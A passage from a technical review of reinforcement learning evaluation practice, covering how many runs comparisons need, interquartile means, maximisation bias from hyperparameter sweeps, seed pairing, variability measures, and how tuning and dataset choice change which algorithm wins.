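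Comparing several algorithms takes even more runs, because the Bonferroni correction divides the allowed error rate among the pairs. With five algorithms, each comparison takes about 70% more runs for the same power.

In the lecture slides *Reliable evaluation in reinforcement learning*, Sigaud suggests that 15 seeds are generally enough. Based on the table above, this is a reasonable rule for differences of about one standard deviation or more. Sigaud also mentions AdaStop, which adds seeds one at a time until it can establish a difference. Like the sequential tests for physical robots, it saves the most runs when the difference is large.

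### Comparing algorithms across many tasks

Most papers compare algorithms on several tasks, which provides more data than a single task but requires a way to combine the scores. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) examined such comparisons in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, using the 26 games of the Atari 100k benchmark. Most earlier results on this benchmark came from three or five runs per game. Agarwal and colleagues trained five published algorithms 100 times on each game, 13,000 runs in total, and drew smaller samples from these runs to see how much the results could vary.

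Researchers usually averaged each game's scores over its runs and reported the median across games. They commonly believed that 20 or 30 runs were enough, but Agarwal and colleagues found that a reasonably precise median required 50 to 100. The published medians had also probably ranked two versions of Rainbow, DER and OTR, in the wrong order.

The median of noisy averages is also biased. Suppose an algorithm always scores 0 on one game and scores 0 or 1 with equal probability on each of two others. The true averages are 0, 0.5 and 0.5, so the true median is 0.5. With one run per game, the median is 1 if it scores 1 on both uncertain games, which happens a quarter of the time, and 0 otherwise, so the median averages 0.25. For SPR, the newest of the five algorithms, the expected median with five runs differed by 0.03 from the expected median with 100 runs, while its lead over a rival was 0.08.

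Agarwal and colleagues recommend the *interquartile mean* (IQM) instead. It pools the scores of all runs on all games, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. With 26 games and ten runs each, it averages the middle 130 of 260 scores. A few extreme games can dominate an ordinary mean but not the IQM, which also varies less between samples than the median. To test this, they compared SPR with a copy whose scores they had raised artificially. With the median, they needed 25 runs to establish a 25% improvement and 100 runs to establish a 10% improvement. They needed fewer with the IQM.

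They also recommend *performance profiles*, which show the fraction of all runs that scored above each score τ. An algorithm whose profile is higher everywhere is better at every level, but profiles often cross. On the longer Atari benchmark, the algorithm IQN had more runs than Rainbow above twice the human score but fewer above most lower scores, a difference that a single average would not show.

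Agarwal and colleagues estimate the IQM's uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the runs within each game and recalculating it. The resulting 95% intervals were accurate with ten runs per game but too narrow with three. Colas and colleagues advise against bootstrap tests with fewer than 50 runs, but they compared algorithms on one task, whereas ten runs on each of 26 games give 260 scores.

Agarwal and colleagues applied these methods to other benchmarks and found many published rankings doubtful. On six simulated control tasks, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they were meant to improve on. On Procgen, a set of 16 video games, several algorithms reported as improvements had only a 50–70% chance of beating the older algorithm on a randomly chosen game.

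The IQM can hide failures because it discards the worst quarter of runs. Patterson and colleagues found rare but catastrophic failures of DQN in nearly every environment they tried. In one, a few agents learned to jump off a cliff at the start of every episode. They argue that the IQM makes most sense across many environments, where it removes games that are trivial or impossible, and that on a single task it can hide the failures a user most needs to know about.

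### Maximisation bias

These calculations all assume that each algorithm's configuration was fixed in advance. Picking the highest score from a sweep biases the result upward. Patterson and colleagues call this maximisation bias and illustrate it with identical configurations.

Suppose 100 configurations all have a true mean of 0 and a run-to-run standard deviation of 1. With five runs each, every average has a standard error of 1/√5 ≈ 0.45. The largest of 100 independent normal values is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning average will be about 2.5 × 0.45 ≈ 1.1, even though all the configurations are equally good. The table gives the expected overstatement of the winner's true mean for other sweeps, in units of the run-to-run standard deviation.

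| Identical configurations | 5 runs each | 10 runs each | 30 runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 1.12 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 1.45 | 1.02 | 0.59 |

If a researcher tries 1,000 configurations of one algorithm and 10 of another, with five runs per configuration, luck alone would give the first algorithm an advantage of about 0.76 standard deviations. That is nearly as large as the measured difference between SAC and TD3.

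The new seeds in two-stage tuning remove this overstatement, but they cannot correct a wrong choice of configuration. Suppose one of the 100 configurations has a true mean of 1 and the other 99 have a mean of 0. With five runs each, the sweep would pick the good one only about 40% of the time. In the other 60%, even 100 new runs would only produce a narrow confidence interval for a bad configuration, which would not reflect the better one that the sweep missed. Patterson and colleagues conclude that two-stage tuning tends to underestimate an algorithm's best performance and to give overconfident estimates.

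One could measure this uncertainty by repeating the entire sweep with new seeds. For 81 configurations with ten runs each, 100 repetitions would take 81,000 runs. Patterson and colleagues propose a *bootstrapped* version that needs only the original 810:

1. Run every configuration N times, for example ten.
2. For each configuration, draw N of its runs at random with replacement and average their scores.
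3. Record the highest average.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and report the mean and spread of the recorded values.

The spread now includes uncertainty about which configuration is best. However, each recorded value is still the maximum of noisy averages, so the procedure doesn't remove maximisation bias. Resampling also adds noise, which increases the bias. With 100 identical configurations and ten runs each, the mean recorded value would be about 1.1 standard deviations too high, compared with 0.8 for an ordinary sweep. One remedy would be to score each winner only on the runs its resample left out, about a third of them when N is ten.

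### Using the same seeds for both algorithms

A researcher can sometimes reduce the number of runs by giving both algorithms the same seeds. A difficult starting position may lower both scores, and subtracting one from the other removes its effect. A paired t-test works on these differences. *FlowCred* (2026), a paper on training video generators, gives the variance of the average difference over N pairs:

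Var = (σ_A² + σ_B² − 2σ_AB)/N

Here σ_AB is the covariance, which measures how much the two scores rise and fall together. If both algorithms have the same standard deviation and their scores have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance, so half as many runs give the same precision. If the scores are uncorrelated, pairing makes no difference. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) found useful positive correlations in an economic simulation with learning agents, but tested only one simulator and one kind of change.

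Colas and colleagues treat runs of different algorithms as unpaired, while Patterson and colleagues recommend pairing them. The right choice depends on where the randomness comes from. *GzDRL* (2026), which presents a robot simulator, reports ten PPO runs with the same environment seed. The learning curves coincided for the five runs that also shared an agent seed, but spread out widely for the five with different agent seeds. Most of the variation on that task came from the agent, so pairing by environment seed would probably help little.

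Pairing can also fail by accident. Patterson and colleagues describe two agents with different network sizes, each sharing a random number generator with its environment. Setting up the larger network uses more random numbers, so the agents start in different places despite having the same seed. Separate generators for the agent and the environment prevent this.

### Precision of the mean and spread between runs

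Even a precisely measured average can describe an algorithm's behavior poorly. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained PPO and SAC 100 times each on 59 simulated control tasks. Each PPO run lasted 10 million steps and each SAC run 1 million, for a total of about 65 billion steps. They scored each run by its average online return.

About 32% of the 118 sets of scores were consistent with a normal distribution. Others were skewed or had two peaks. With 100 runs, a test of normality can detect fairly small departures, and averages of many runs are often close to normal even when individual scores are not. But some departures were large. On a task where the agent must swing a pendulum upright, for example, 30% of PPO runs failed.

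Suppose 30% of runs fail and score 0, while the rest score 800. The mean is 560 and the standard deviation is about 367. With 100 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the mean is roughly 488 to 632, and no run scores in that range. The interval measures uncertainty about the mean, so it shrinks towards a single point as the number of runs grows, while the failure rate stays at 30%. Even a band of one standard deviation around the mean, from 193 to 927, excludes every failed run.

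Tanaka and Mahmood propose measuring spread with a percentile range, which they call the *min-max IPR-90*:

100% × (95th percentile − 5th percentile) / (highest possible score − lowest possible score)

If no theoretical limits are available, they use the highest and lowest scores in their experiments. In the illustration, where scores can run from 0 to 1,000, the range is 80%. They suggest 5% as a reasonable target because it was the largest value in their supervised learning experiments.

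They also compared PPO and SAC with two model-based algorithms, TD-MPC and TD-MPC2. Over 21 tasks on which all four could learn, the average range was 29% for PPO, 20% for SAC, 18% for TD-MPC2 and 12% for TD-MPC. The range should be read alongside the scores, because an algorithm that always fails has a range near zero. On 17 of the 48 tasks in the wider comparison, even TD-MPC's 95th-percentile run scored below 200 out of 1,000.

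A percentile range from a few runs will usually be too narrow. The range from the worst to the best of five runs covers, on average, only two thirds of the distribution. Patterson and colleagues prefer a *tolerance interval*, which widens the range to allow for this. The user chooses a proportion of agents to cover, such as 90%, and a level of confidence, such as 95%. With those values and no assumptions about the shape of the distribution, the interval requires at least 46 runs. Tanaka and Mahmood consider tolerance intervals rigorous but harder to interpret than percentile ranges.

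Rare failures are the hardest to detect. In an example from Patterson and colleagues, about 5% of DQN runs on Puddle World did very badly. Ten runs have a 60% chance of including none of these failures, in which case both the average and its confidence interval look too good. They found 30 runs enough to estimate the average accurately in this example, but 30 runs still have a 21% chance of including no failure. A 95% chance of seeing at least one takes 59 runs.

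### The case for fewer runs

One argument for using few runs is that computing budgets are limited. Agarwal and colleagues note that five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games take over 1,000 GPU-days with the standard procedure. At that rate, 100 runs per game would take more than 20,000 GPU-days. To do that many runs on a fixed budget, a researcher would have to test fewer games, shorten training or use smaller models.

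Testing on fewer tasks can be a worse compromise than doing fewer runs on each task. Suppose the true difference between two algorithms varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 10, and a single pair of runs measures the difference on one task with a standard error of 20. With M tasks and N pairs of runs on each, the variance of the average difference is 10²/M + 20²/(MN), if the tasks are a random sample of those that matter. The table shows three ways to use 100 runs of each algorithm.

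| Tasks | Runs per task | Standard error, average over all such tasks | Standard error, one tested task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10.2 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 5 | 3.0 | 8.9 |
| 100 | 1 | 2.2 | 20.0 |

Many tasks with few runs each are clearly better for a claim about tasks in general, but much worse for a claim about one task or about how often an algorithm fails on it. Benchmark tasks are also rarely a random sample, so figures for tasks in general are optimistic.

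Model size involves a similar choice. The compute for five runs of a large model might be enough for 100 runs of a small one, but the researcher would then have to assume that the ranking stays the same at the larger size. Tanaka and Mahmood acknowledge that their percentile measures are less applicable when a single run takes a lot of compute, as with large language models.

Some claims don't need many runs. If nobody has solved a problem before, one successful agent proves that it can be solved. Patterson and colleagues accept such demonstrations as useful research, but distinguish them from studies that compare algorithms. For comparisons, they advise researchers with limited compute to choose a narrower question or a less computationally demanding environment rather than run a flawed experiment.

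Agarwal and colleagues doubt that faster computers will solve the problem of too few runs, since benchmarks tend to get more demanding as computing power grows. They think researchers should keep using a few runs where necessary but report the uncertainty. This is a sensible compromise for broad benchmarks, but a valid confidence interval from five runs will often be too wide to rank two similar algorithms.

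### Evidence that would settle the number

The number of runs a comparison needs depends on the smallest difference that matters, the spread between runs, how often runs fail, and whether the claim concerns one task or many. Researchers have to judge what difference matters, but they could estimate the spread and the failure rate from a large pilot study.

Large public collections of runs could provide better rules of thumb. Tanaka and Mahmood have released their data, so anyone could repeatedly draw 5, 10 or 20 runs of PPO and SAC on each task and count how often the smaller samples give the same ranking as all 100. Agarwal and colleagues did something similar for Atari 100k. If ten runs gave the right order 95% of the time for differences practitioners care about, the usual practice would be adequate for those tasks.

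Such a test would still cover only fixed configurations. To include the uncertainty from tuning, researchers would need many runs of every configuration in a sweep, so that they could simulate choosing a configuration as well as making the final comparison.

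## Whether tuning changes which algorithm wins

Most researchers run a sweep and publish only the results of the winning configuration, so readers cannot tell how the ranking of algorithms would have changed with more or less tuning. For *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets, using nearly a million GPU-hours, and released all the results.

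All ten algorithms learn offline. Half of the datasets come from Atari games, and half from mazes and simulated robots with continuous controls. The researchers ran five of the algorithms on both halves and the other five only on the continuous tasks. For each algorithm and dataset, they usually tried about 200 configurations and trained each once. They rescaled the returns so that a random policy scores 0 and the policy that produced the data scores 1.

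Training used no interaction with the environment, but configurations were chosen by running each finished policy there for 100 episodes, about 16 million in all. The results therefore show how the algorithms compare when a user can test every candidate online. A user with only logged data would have to choose by fitted Q-evaluation or a similar method. The ranking could then differ, because some algorithms produce policies that are harder to evaluate from logged data, as D4PG did in the experiments by Paine and colleagues.

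### Published settings and tuned settings

Omi and colleagues compared their own tuned versions of several algorithms with the original code on 49 datasets. They ran the original code with the settings its creators recommended or those reported for the most similar dataset. With these published settings, BCQ, which keeps the policy close to the logged actions, ranked above IQL, which learns values without querying actions outside the log. After tuning, IQL ranked higher.

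The order changed on two measures, the interquartile mean and the *optimality gap*, which is the average shortfall from a target score (here 1), with scores above the target counted as zero shortfall. A researcher who used either algorithm as a baseline could therefore have drawn a different conclusion depending on whose settings they used.

The two sets of results differed in more than tuning. The tuned versions of these algorithms came from a different software library. Their scores were averages over the best quarter of configurations, while the published settings had three runs each. The 49 datasets also exclude eight from a maze task on which BCQ was the strongest of all ten algorithms.

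Averaging the best quarter could favour algorithms with a few lucky runs. To check this, the researchers picked one strong configuration for each algorithm and dataset and trained it with five new seeds. They compared the resulting ranking with the one from the best-quarter average using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if every pair of algorithms is in the same order, −1 if every pair is reversed, and 0 if as many pairs agree as disagree. τ was 0.94 for the interquartile mean and 0.83 for the optimality gap, so the scoring rule had little effect on the order of the tuned algorithms.

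Tuning also helped behaviour cloning, which often came last in earlier comparisons but ranked near the middle on the continuous tasks. On Atari, a version that copies only the better episodes had the highest interquartile mean, at 0.99, followed by plain cloning at 0.95 and conservative Q-learning (CQL) at 0.91. Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.1, so the order of these three is uncertain.

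But CQL came last on the continuous tasks even after tuning. The original CQL code, run with its published settings, did about as well on these tasks as the tuned version, so poor tuning or a faulty implementation probably doesn't explain the low ranking.

### How much tuning a ranking needs

With a smaller budget, a search may find good configurations before it gives a reliable ranking. On the continuous tasks, most of the improvement in the best score came within the first 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking took longer to approach the one from the full search. On Atari, by contrast, the ranking settled after 10 to 25 trials, while the best scores kept rising.

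Omi and colleagues suggest 25 to 50 trials as a practical compromise. With 100 evaluation episodes per trial, that is 2,500 to 5,000 online episodes for each algorithm on each dataset.

They also found that results varied more between configurations than between seeds in 92% of 731 combinations of algorithm and dataset, or in 83% after removing outliers. More seeds would therefore not make up for a poor search. However, the search ranges were wide and included many bad settings that an experienced user would avoid. Among the best quarter of configurations, the choice of configuration mattered about as much as the seed.

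To find out which hyperparameters matter, the researchers calculated the rank correlation ρ between each hyperparameter and the score, then expressed its size as a share of the total:

s_h = |ρ_h| / Σ_j |ρ_j|

A few hyperparameters usually mattered much more than the rest. For VQ-BeT, an imitation algorithm with 12 tuned hyperparameters, the top three in each environment typically accounted for about 75% of the total importance, compared with 25% if all 12 had mattered equally. The learning rate mattered most for every algorithm on Atari. On the continuous tasks, the discount factor mattered most for BCQ and the number of hidden units for Decision Transformer. A researcher who tunes only the learning rate would therefore put some algorithms at a disadvantage.

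Correlation can miss important hyperparameters. If scores peak at a middle value and fall equally on both sides, the correlation is close to zero however steep the fall. Small correlations are also weak evidence with about 200 runs, since chance alone would typically produce values of around 0.05. For behaviour cloning on Atari, the learning rate had a median correlation of 0.23, clearly above that level, but weight decay had only 0.08.

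### The choice of datasets

Even when algorithms are well tuned, their ranking can depend on which datasets the benchmark includes. Omi and colleagues drew 2,000 random subsets of the continuous datasets at each of several sizes and ranked the algorithms on each subset. ACT, an imitation algorithm that predicts short sequences of actions, performed best across all 57 datasets combined. But a different algorithm won on both measures in 25% of subsets of ten datasets, 21% of subsets of 15, and 15% of subsets of 20.

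The researchers also searched these subsets for ones that favoured particular algorithms. ACT won by a clear margin on one subset of 12 datasets, as did Decision Transformer on one of ten and BCQ on another of 12. These sizes are realistic, since the paper that introduced Decision Transformer used 12 continuous datasets. It would therefore be easy to select datasets that favour an algorithm, though this doesn't show that anyone has done so.

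The ranking of algorithms also depended on the source of the data. ACT did best on human demonstrations, IQL on data from agents trained by reinforcement learning, BCQ on data from scripted controllers, and Decision Transformer on data partly produced by behaviour cloning. Kendall's τ between the rankings for two sources averaged about 0.17, which means that about 58% of algorithm pairs were in the same order. For random groups of datasets of the same sizes, it averaged 0.26, or about 63%. The difference is modest, and most of the groups had only four to eight datasets, but an average over all the sources would not show it.

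### Scoring an algorithm over random hyperparameters

The rankings so far compare algorithms at or near their best settings. Jordan, Cohen and Thomas (2018), in *Using Cumulative Distribution Based Performance Analysis to Benchmark Models*, object that such results show "what an algorithm can achieve, not what it is likely to achieve". They propose drawing a new random configuration and a new seed for every run, and reporting the whole distribution of scores. If Z is the score of a random run, the distribution is

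F(z) = Pr(Z ≤ z)

One can then compare average scores, or the average of the best 10% of runs for a user who plans to tune.

Suppose algorithm A scores 100 with 10% of its configurations and 20 with the rest, while algorithm B scores 80 with 70% of its configurations and 20 with the rest. The table shows the expected score of the best configuration that random search finds, ignoring differences between seeds.

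| Configurations tried | Algorithm A | Algorithm B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 62 |
| 5 | 53 | 80 |
| 10 | 72 | 80 |
| 20 | 90 | 80 |
| 50 | 100 | 80 |

B wins with up to 13 trials, and A wins with 14 or more. Researchers who tuned both algorithms thoroughly would report A as the winner, but B would be the better choice for someone who can run only ten trials. Anyone who tunes by random search could draw such a curve from the trials they already have.

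Jordan, Chandak and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, developed the idea into a full ranking method. They require every algorithm to be *complete*, meaning it needs no input except basic facts about the environment, such as the number of actions. An algorithm can meet this requirement by adapting its hyperparameters as it learns, tuning them within the run, or drawing them at random. To show why the rule is needed, they give the extreme example of an algorithm that treats every parameter of its policy as a hyperparameter. The hyperparameter sweep would then find the policy, and the result would be credited to the algorithm even though it had learned nothing.

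To compare scores across environments, they ask how often one algorithm does at least as well as another. If X_{i,j} is the score of a random run of algorithm i in environment j, and F_{k,j} is the distribution of scores for algorithm k, then E[F_{k,j}(X_{i,j})] is the probability that a run of i scores at least as high as a run of k. In the example above, this probability is 90% for B against A and 37% for A against B. (They add up to more than 100% because ties count for both.) The overall score is a weighted average:

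y_i = Σ_j Σ_k q_{j,k} E[F_{k,j}(X_{i,j})]

The weights q come from a game in which one player picks an algorithm to maximise the score, while an opponent picks the environment and the comparison algorithm to minimise it. This stops an algorithm from scoring higher just because the benchmark contains many similar tasks that suit it.

One study ranked 11 algorithms on 15 small environments, running each algorithm 10,000 times on each environment. The top two, with scores of 0.46 and 0.44, were versions of Sarsa and Q-learning that set their own step size. PPO came last with 0.05. All the algorithms did nearly as well as possible with good settings, and they differed mainly in how often they failed. Only the top two were reliably better than the rest, so PPO's last place is weak evidence that it is worse than the other eight.

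These scores also depend on the ranges from which hyperparameters are sampled. Wide ranges make an algorithm look fragile, and narrow ranges can hide the earlier tuning used to choose them. Jordan, Cohen and Thomas acknowledge this and want an algorithm's creators to specify how users should choose its hyperparameters. Adkins and colleagues object that in practice people do not choose settings at random.

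### Measuring the benefit of tuning each task

Adkins and colleagues instead measure how much an algorithm gains when users tune it separately for each environment. They first put the scores from different environments on a common scale. If p(e,h) is the average return of configuration h in environment e over the whole of training, the normalised score is

Γ(e,h) = (p(e,h) − p₅(e)) / (p₉₅(e) − p₅(e))

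where p₅ and p₉₅ are the 5th and 95th percentiles of all the results in that environment. The algorithm's *hyperparameter sensitivity* is then

Φ = mean over e of [max over h of Γ(e,h)] − max over h of [mean over e of Γ(e,h)]

The first term is the average score when each environment gets its own best configuration, and the second is the average score of the best single configuration.

| Configuration | Score on task 1 | Score on task 2 | Average |
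|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.75 |

In this example, tuning each task separately gives an average of (0.9 + 1.0)/2 = 0.95. The best single configuration is the third, which averages 0.75, so the sensitivity is 0.20.

The researchers applied the measure to PPO and six variants that rescale its observations, value targets or advantage estimates. Some of these changes come from DreamerV3, and their supporters had said they made agents easier to tune. The researchers tested each version with 625 hyperparameter configurations on five simulated robot tasks, running each configuration 200 times per task for 3 million steps. In total, this took more than 4.3 million runs and 13 trillion steps.

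No variant both improved the tuned score and reduced sensitivity. All three ways of rescaling the advantage raised both. With the two percentile-based methods, sensitivity (Φ) rose by more than the tuned score. The score of the best single configuration is the tuned score minus Φ, so it must have fallen. These two variants therefore beat plain PPO when the user tunes for each task, but do worse than plain PPO when one configuration has to be used for all five tasks. The more common method, which subtracts the mean of each batch and divides by its standard deviation, beat plain PPO in both cases.

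A second measure, *effective hyperparameter dimensionality*, counts how many hyperparameters a user must tune for each task to reach 95% of the fully tuned score. It can distinguish two algorithms with the same sensitivity when one needs careful tuning of a single hyperparameter and the other needs several tuned together. One of the percentile methods needed more hyperparameters tuned than plain PPO, and their ranking changed with the number tuned.

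Both measures depend on the tasks and on the grid of values. Adkins and colleagues found that dropping any one of the five tasks left the variants in mostly the same positions relative to plain PPO. They discarded configurations that diverged in more than 10% of runs and ignored any diverged runs in the remaining configurations. This probably makes fragile variants look safer than they are.

The sensitivity measure also needs many runs, because it compares two maxima of noisy scores. Noise inflates the first term more, since the second averages over tasks before taking the maximum. If 625 configurations were equally good on all five tasks, and scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2, the true sensitivity would be zero, but the measured value would be about 0.15 with five runs per configuration and about 0.02 with 200. Researchers can calculate the measure from an ordinary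 sweep, but most sweeps have too few runs to make it reliable.

### Untuned baselines and short runs

Researchers who propose a new algorithm usually know it well and have spent months adjusting it. If they run older algorithms with default settings, the comparison partly measures the extra tuning the new one received. Jordan, Chandak and colleagues cite work in which further tuning removed the apparent differences between new methods and their baselines.

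In 2023, Sullivan and colleagues added changes from DreamerV3 to PPO without tuning any of the versions. They reported that, in environments where rewards were not clipped, one of the most useful changes was compressing large value targets with a logarithmic function. Adkins and colleagues tuned the variants and found that the same change lowered performance. They say that tuning significantly affected the variants' relative performance. But they also used different tasks, whose rewards may vary too little in size for the compression to help, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from tuning.

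Giving every algorithm the same number of trials reduces this problem, but the number chosen can still favour one algorithm. In the example with algorithms A and B, ten trials each favours B and 20 each favours A. The ranking also depended on the budget in the earlier experiments that counted the data used for tuning, where plain PPO overtook PPO with generalised advantage estimation.

The length of a run can also change which algorithm wins when learning curves cross. Suppose one Atari agent quickly reaches a score of 60 and stays there, while another climbs steadily from 0 to 100 over 200 million frames. The first has the higher score until 120 million frames, so it would win a comparison that ended at 40 or 100 million. Tuning on short runs adds to this effect because it selects configurations that learn quickly, as in the experiments with 1% of an agent's lifetime.

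Omi and colleagues tried to avoid this by choosing training lengths at which performance levelled off on a few test datasets. They also extended the training of Diffusion Policy, one of the weakest algorithms on the continuous tasks, from 100 to 300 passes through the data. Its scores barely improved, so too little training probably does not explain its low rank.

### Whether ranking is the right aim

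Some researchers think that ranking algorithms, however accurately, is the wrong goal. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position: Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research* that a benchmark can show which algorithm did well but not why, and that a reliable ranking takes more runs than most researchers can carry out.

To estimate how many runs a comparison needs, Jordan, White and colleagues ran eight algorithms about 334,000 times each on 14 small environments, then drew smaller samples from the results. They conclude that confidence intervals for average performance need at least 100 runs per algorithm and environment to be trustworthy. Identifying the best algorithm could take 1,000 or more if the environments are weighted to guard against a selection that favours one algorithm, unless one algorithm is clearly better everywhere. These figures are higher than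 those of Agarwal and colleagues, who discarded extreme scores. Jordan, White and colleagues use the mean because they want the ranking to reflect failures.

They recommend more *scientific testing*, meaning controlled experiments on how an algorithm works. They examined 144 non-theoretical reinforcement learning papers from NeurIPS 2022, a major machine learning conference, and found that 91% contained benchmark comparisons and 35% contained scientific tests.

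Their own example compares exploration methods in a small grid world of four rooms. One method gives the agent a bonus for actions it has rarely taken, and another starts episodes in states it has rarely visited. The researchers ran each method 100 times and measured how far the agent's policy was from the best one in every state, as well as its return from the usual starting point. Starting in rarely visited states improved the policy over more of the grid. None of the methods came close to the best policy everywhere, possibly because the step size never shrank. The return from the usual starting point would not have revealed this.

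Such experiments can also work when a researcher can do only one long run. The researcher can save the agent, switch its exploration method for a short time, measure the effect, then restore the saved agent and try another method. This shows how the methods affect one agent, though agents trained with other seeds might respond differently.

Patterson and colleagues take a similar view, again comparing the field to animal research. Biologists put rats in mazes to study how rats learn and explore, not to find out how fast they can run mazes. Similarly, an experiment should aim to explain an algorithm's properties rather than show that the algorithm is good. *Can we hop in general?* (2024), a paper on the Hopper task, adds that researchers still need to work out what their benchmarks represent.

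The main reply is that people who use these algorithms have to choose one. An explanation of how exploration works in a grid world may not tell an engineer whether to use PPO or SAC on a robot. Researchers also need comparisons to know whether a new method is an improvement. *Open RL Benchmark* (2024) describes how missing data, poor documentation and limited computing power make baselines hard to reproduce, and offers a shared collection of experiments to address this. Jordan, White and colleagues would keep benchmarks to check that an idea still works outside a controlled experiment, but with weaker claims about which algorithm is best.

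A practitioner only needs a good choice for one task, not a universal ranking. Omi and colleagues trained a model to predict which of their ten algorithms would do best on a dataset, based on features such as its source, episode length and number of observations. On types of environment the model had not seen, its three suggestions included the best algorithm for 63% of datasets, compared with 47% for the top three on the overall leaderboard. A user who tried all three suggestions and kept the best would score an average of 0.03 below the best of the ten in normalised score, compared with 0.09 below using the leaderboard. These figures assume that the user tunes every suggested algorithm well, so the shortlist reduces the number of tuning sweeps from ten to three but does not shorten each sweep.

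## Whether hyperparameters carry over to new tasks and larger scales

If good settings carried over from one task to another, or from a small run to a large one, most sweeps would be unnecessary. In the example experiment, reusing a known configuration would have avoided the sweep, which took 810 million of the 870 million steps.

### Tuning on a few games

Bellemare and colleagues relied on this idea when they introduced the Atari benchmark in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012). They tuned the learning rate, exploration rate, discount factor and one other parameter of Sarsa(λ), a relative of Q-learning, on five games: Asterix, Beam Rider, Freeway, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They then tested the same values on 50 other games, drawn at random from a list of 123.

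*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) compares this split to the training and test sets of supervised learning. Testing agents on entirely new problems would be ideal but is impractical, and unseen games are the nearest substitute. Castro pointed out that researchers have since largely dropped the split.

The split keeps the test scores from being inflated by tuning on the test games, but it doesn't show that the settings suit those games. To find that out, researchers have to tune on the test games as well and measure how much better the agents do.

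### One configuration for a whole set of tasks

Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, score an algorithm by how well it does when it must use the same configuration in every environment. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Run every configuration a few times, for example three, in every environment.
2. Replace each score with the fraction of all runs in that environment, by any algorithm under any configuration, that scored lower.
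3. Average these fractions over the environments and keep the configuration with the highest average.
4. Run that configuration many more times in each environment and report the results.

They tried it on six small control tasks with DQN, a version of DQN with a different loss function, and two older algorithms that use hand-designed features instead of a neural network. Each algorithm had 48 or 72 configurations. They ran every configuration 250 times on every task and treated the resulting ranking of the algorithms as correct. They then simulated 10,000 papers by drawing small samples from these runs. The table shows how often the simulated papers had the wrong ranking when hyperparameters were tuned separately for each task.

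| Task | 3 runs | 10 runs | 30 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 47% | 31% | 22% | 1% |
| Cartpole | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cliff World | 54% | 19% | 14% | 0% |
| Lunar Lander | 16% | 7% | 1% | 0% |
| Mountain Car | 22% | 9% | 7% | 0% |
| Puddle World | 18% | 16% | 8% | 0% |

With one shared configuration per algorithm, three tuning runs were enough for all 10,000 papers to rank the algorithms correctly overall. This took 1,762 processor-hours, including 250 final runs per task, compared with 2,208 for separate tuning with ten runs. The comparison somewhat favors the shared configuration because it uses an average over six tasks, which is easier to rank. On individual tasks, the rankings still varied between papers.

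Sharing a configuration also lowered performance, in some cases by almost 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The DQN variant looked reliable when tuned for each task, but with a shared configuration it did worse than a random policy on Cliff World and Lunar Lander, because the configuration that worked best overall worked badly on those two tasks.

Patterson and colleagues also tested the older Atari practice of tuning on a subset of tasks. In each simulated paper, they tuned on two of the six tasks, chosen at random, and then tested on all six. The ranking of the algorithms varied widely between simulated papers, even with 100 runs per configuration. Three runs on every task were therefore a better basis for a ranking than 100 runs on a third of the tasks. But two tasks are a very small sample, and five Atari games might represent other Atari games better than two of these tasks represent the other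 four.

The main benchmark doesn't test transfer to new tasks, because it selects and scores the configuration on the same environments. A high score would show that one configuration can work well across those environments. Testing whether it also works on others would require holding some environments out, as in the cross-validation over whole environments described earlier.

The benchmark is still useful for comparing algorithms. Patterson and colleagues used it to test whether DDPG explores better with noise that is correlated from one step to the next or with independent noise. They tried 36 configurations on 28 simulated control tasks, with three runs per task, and then ran the chosen configurations 30 times per task. They found no meaningful difference, and correlated noise did better on only 10 of the 28 tasks.

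### Consistency across agents, games and training lengths

Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning*, measured transfer on 26 Atari games. They varied 12 hyperparameters of two agents, with five seeds each, for a total of about 108,000 runs. The agents were DER, a version of Rainbow tuned for short training, and DrQ(ε), a variant of DQN. Training lasted either 100,000 agent steps (400,000 frames) or 40 million frames.

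DER shows why training length matters when choosing hyperparameters. SimPLe had beaten Rainbow on the 100,000-step benchmark, but other researchers then retuned Rainbow for that benchmark and beat SimPLe. The retuned version, DER, updates its network at every step and uses ten-step returns, while Rainbow updates every four steps and uses three-step returns.

The researchers rank the candidate values of each hyperparameter by final performance in each setting, giving values with overlapping error ranges similar ranks. If h is one of m candidate values, its inconsistency is

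(highest rank of h − lowest rank of h) / (m − 1)

The *tuning hyperparameter consistency* (THC) score is the average inconsistency over all m values. It is 0 if the ranking is the same everywhere, and a high score means that the hyperparameter probably needs retuning. For example, if three values rank 1, 2, 3 in one game and 3, 2, 1 in another, their inconsistencies are 1, 0 and 1, and the score is 0.67.

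The best values mostly carried over between the two agents, where every score was below 0.5, but mostly did not carry over between training lengths. When the training length changed, the update period and the Adam optimiser's ε (a small constant that mainly prevents division by zero) needed retuning. The best values carried over least between games, where the scores were highest.

The score exaggerates this last difference because it uses the full range of ranks, and there were 26 games but only two agents. If three values were ranked at random, the score would average about 0.44 over two agents and almost 1 over 26 games. The score also doesn't measure how much return is lost by using a poorly ranked value. However, the returns in individual games support the conclusion. For example, the best batch sizes for Kangaroo were among the worst for Gopher.

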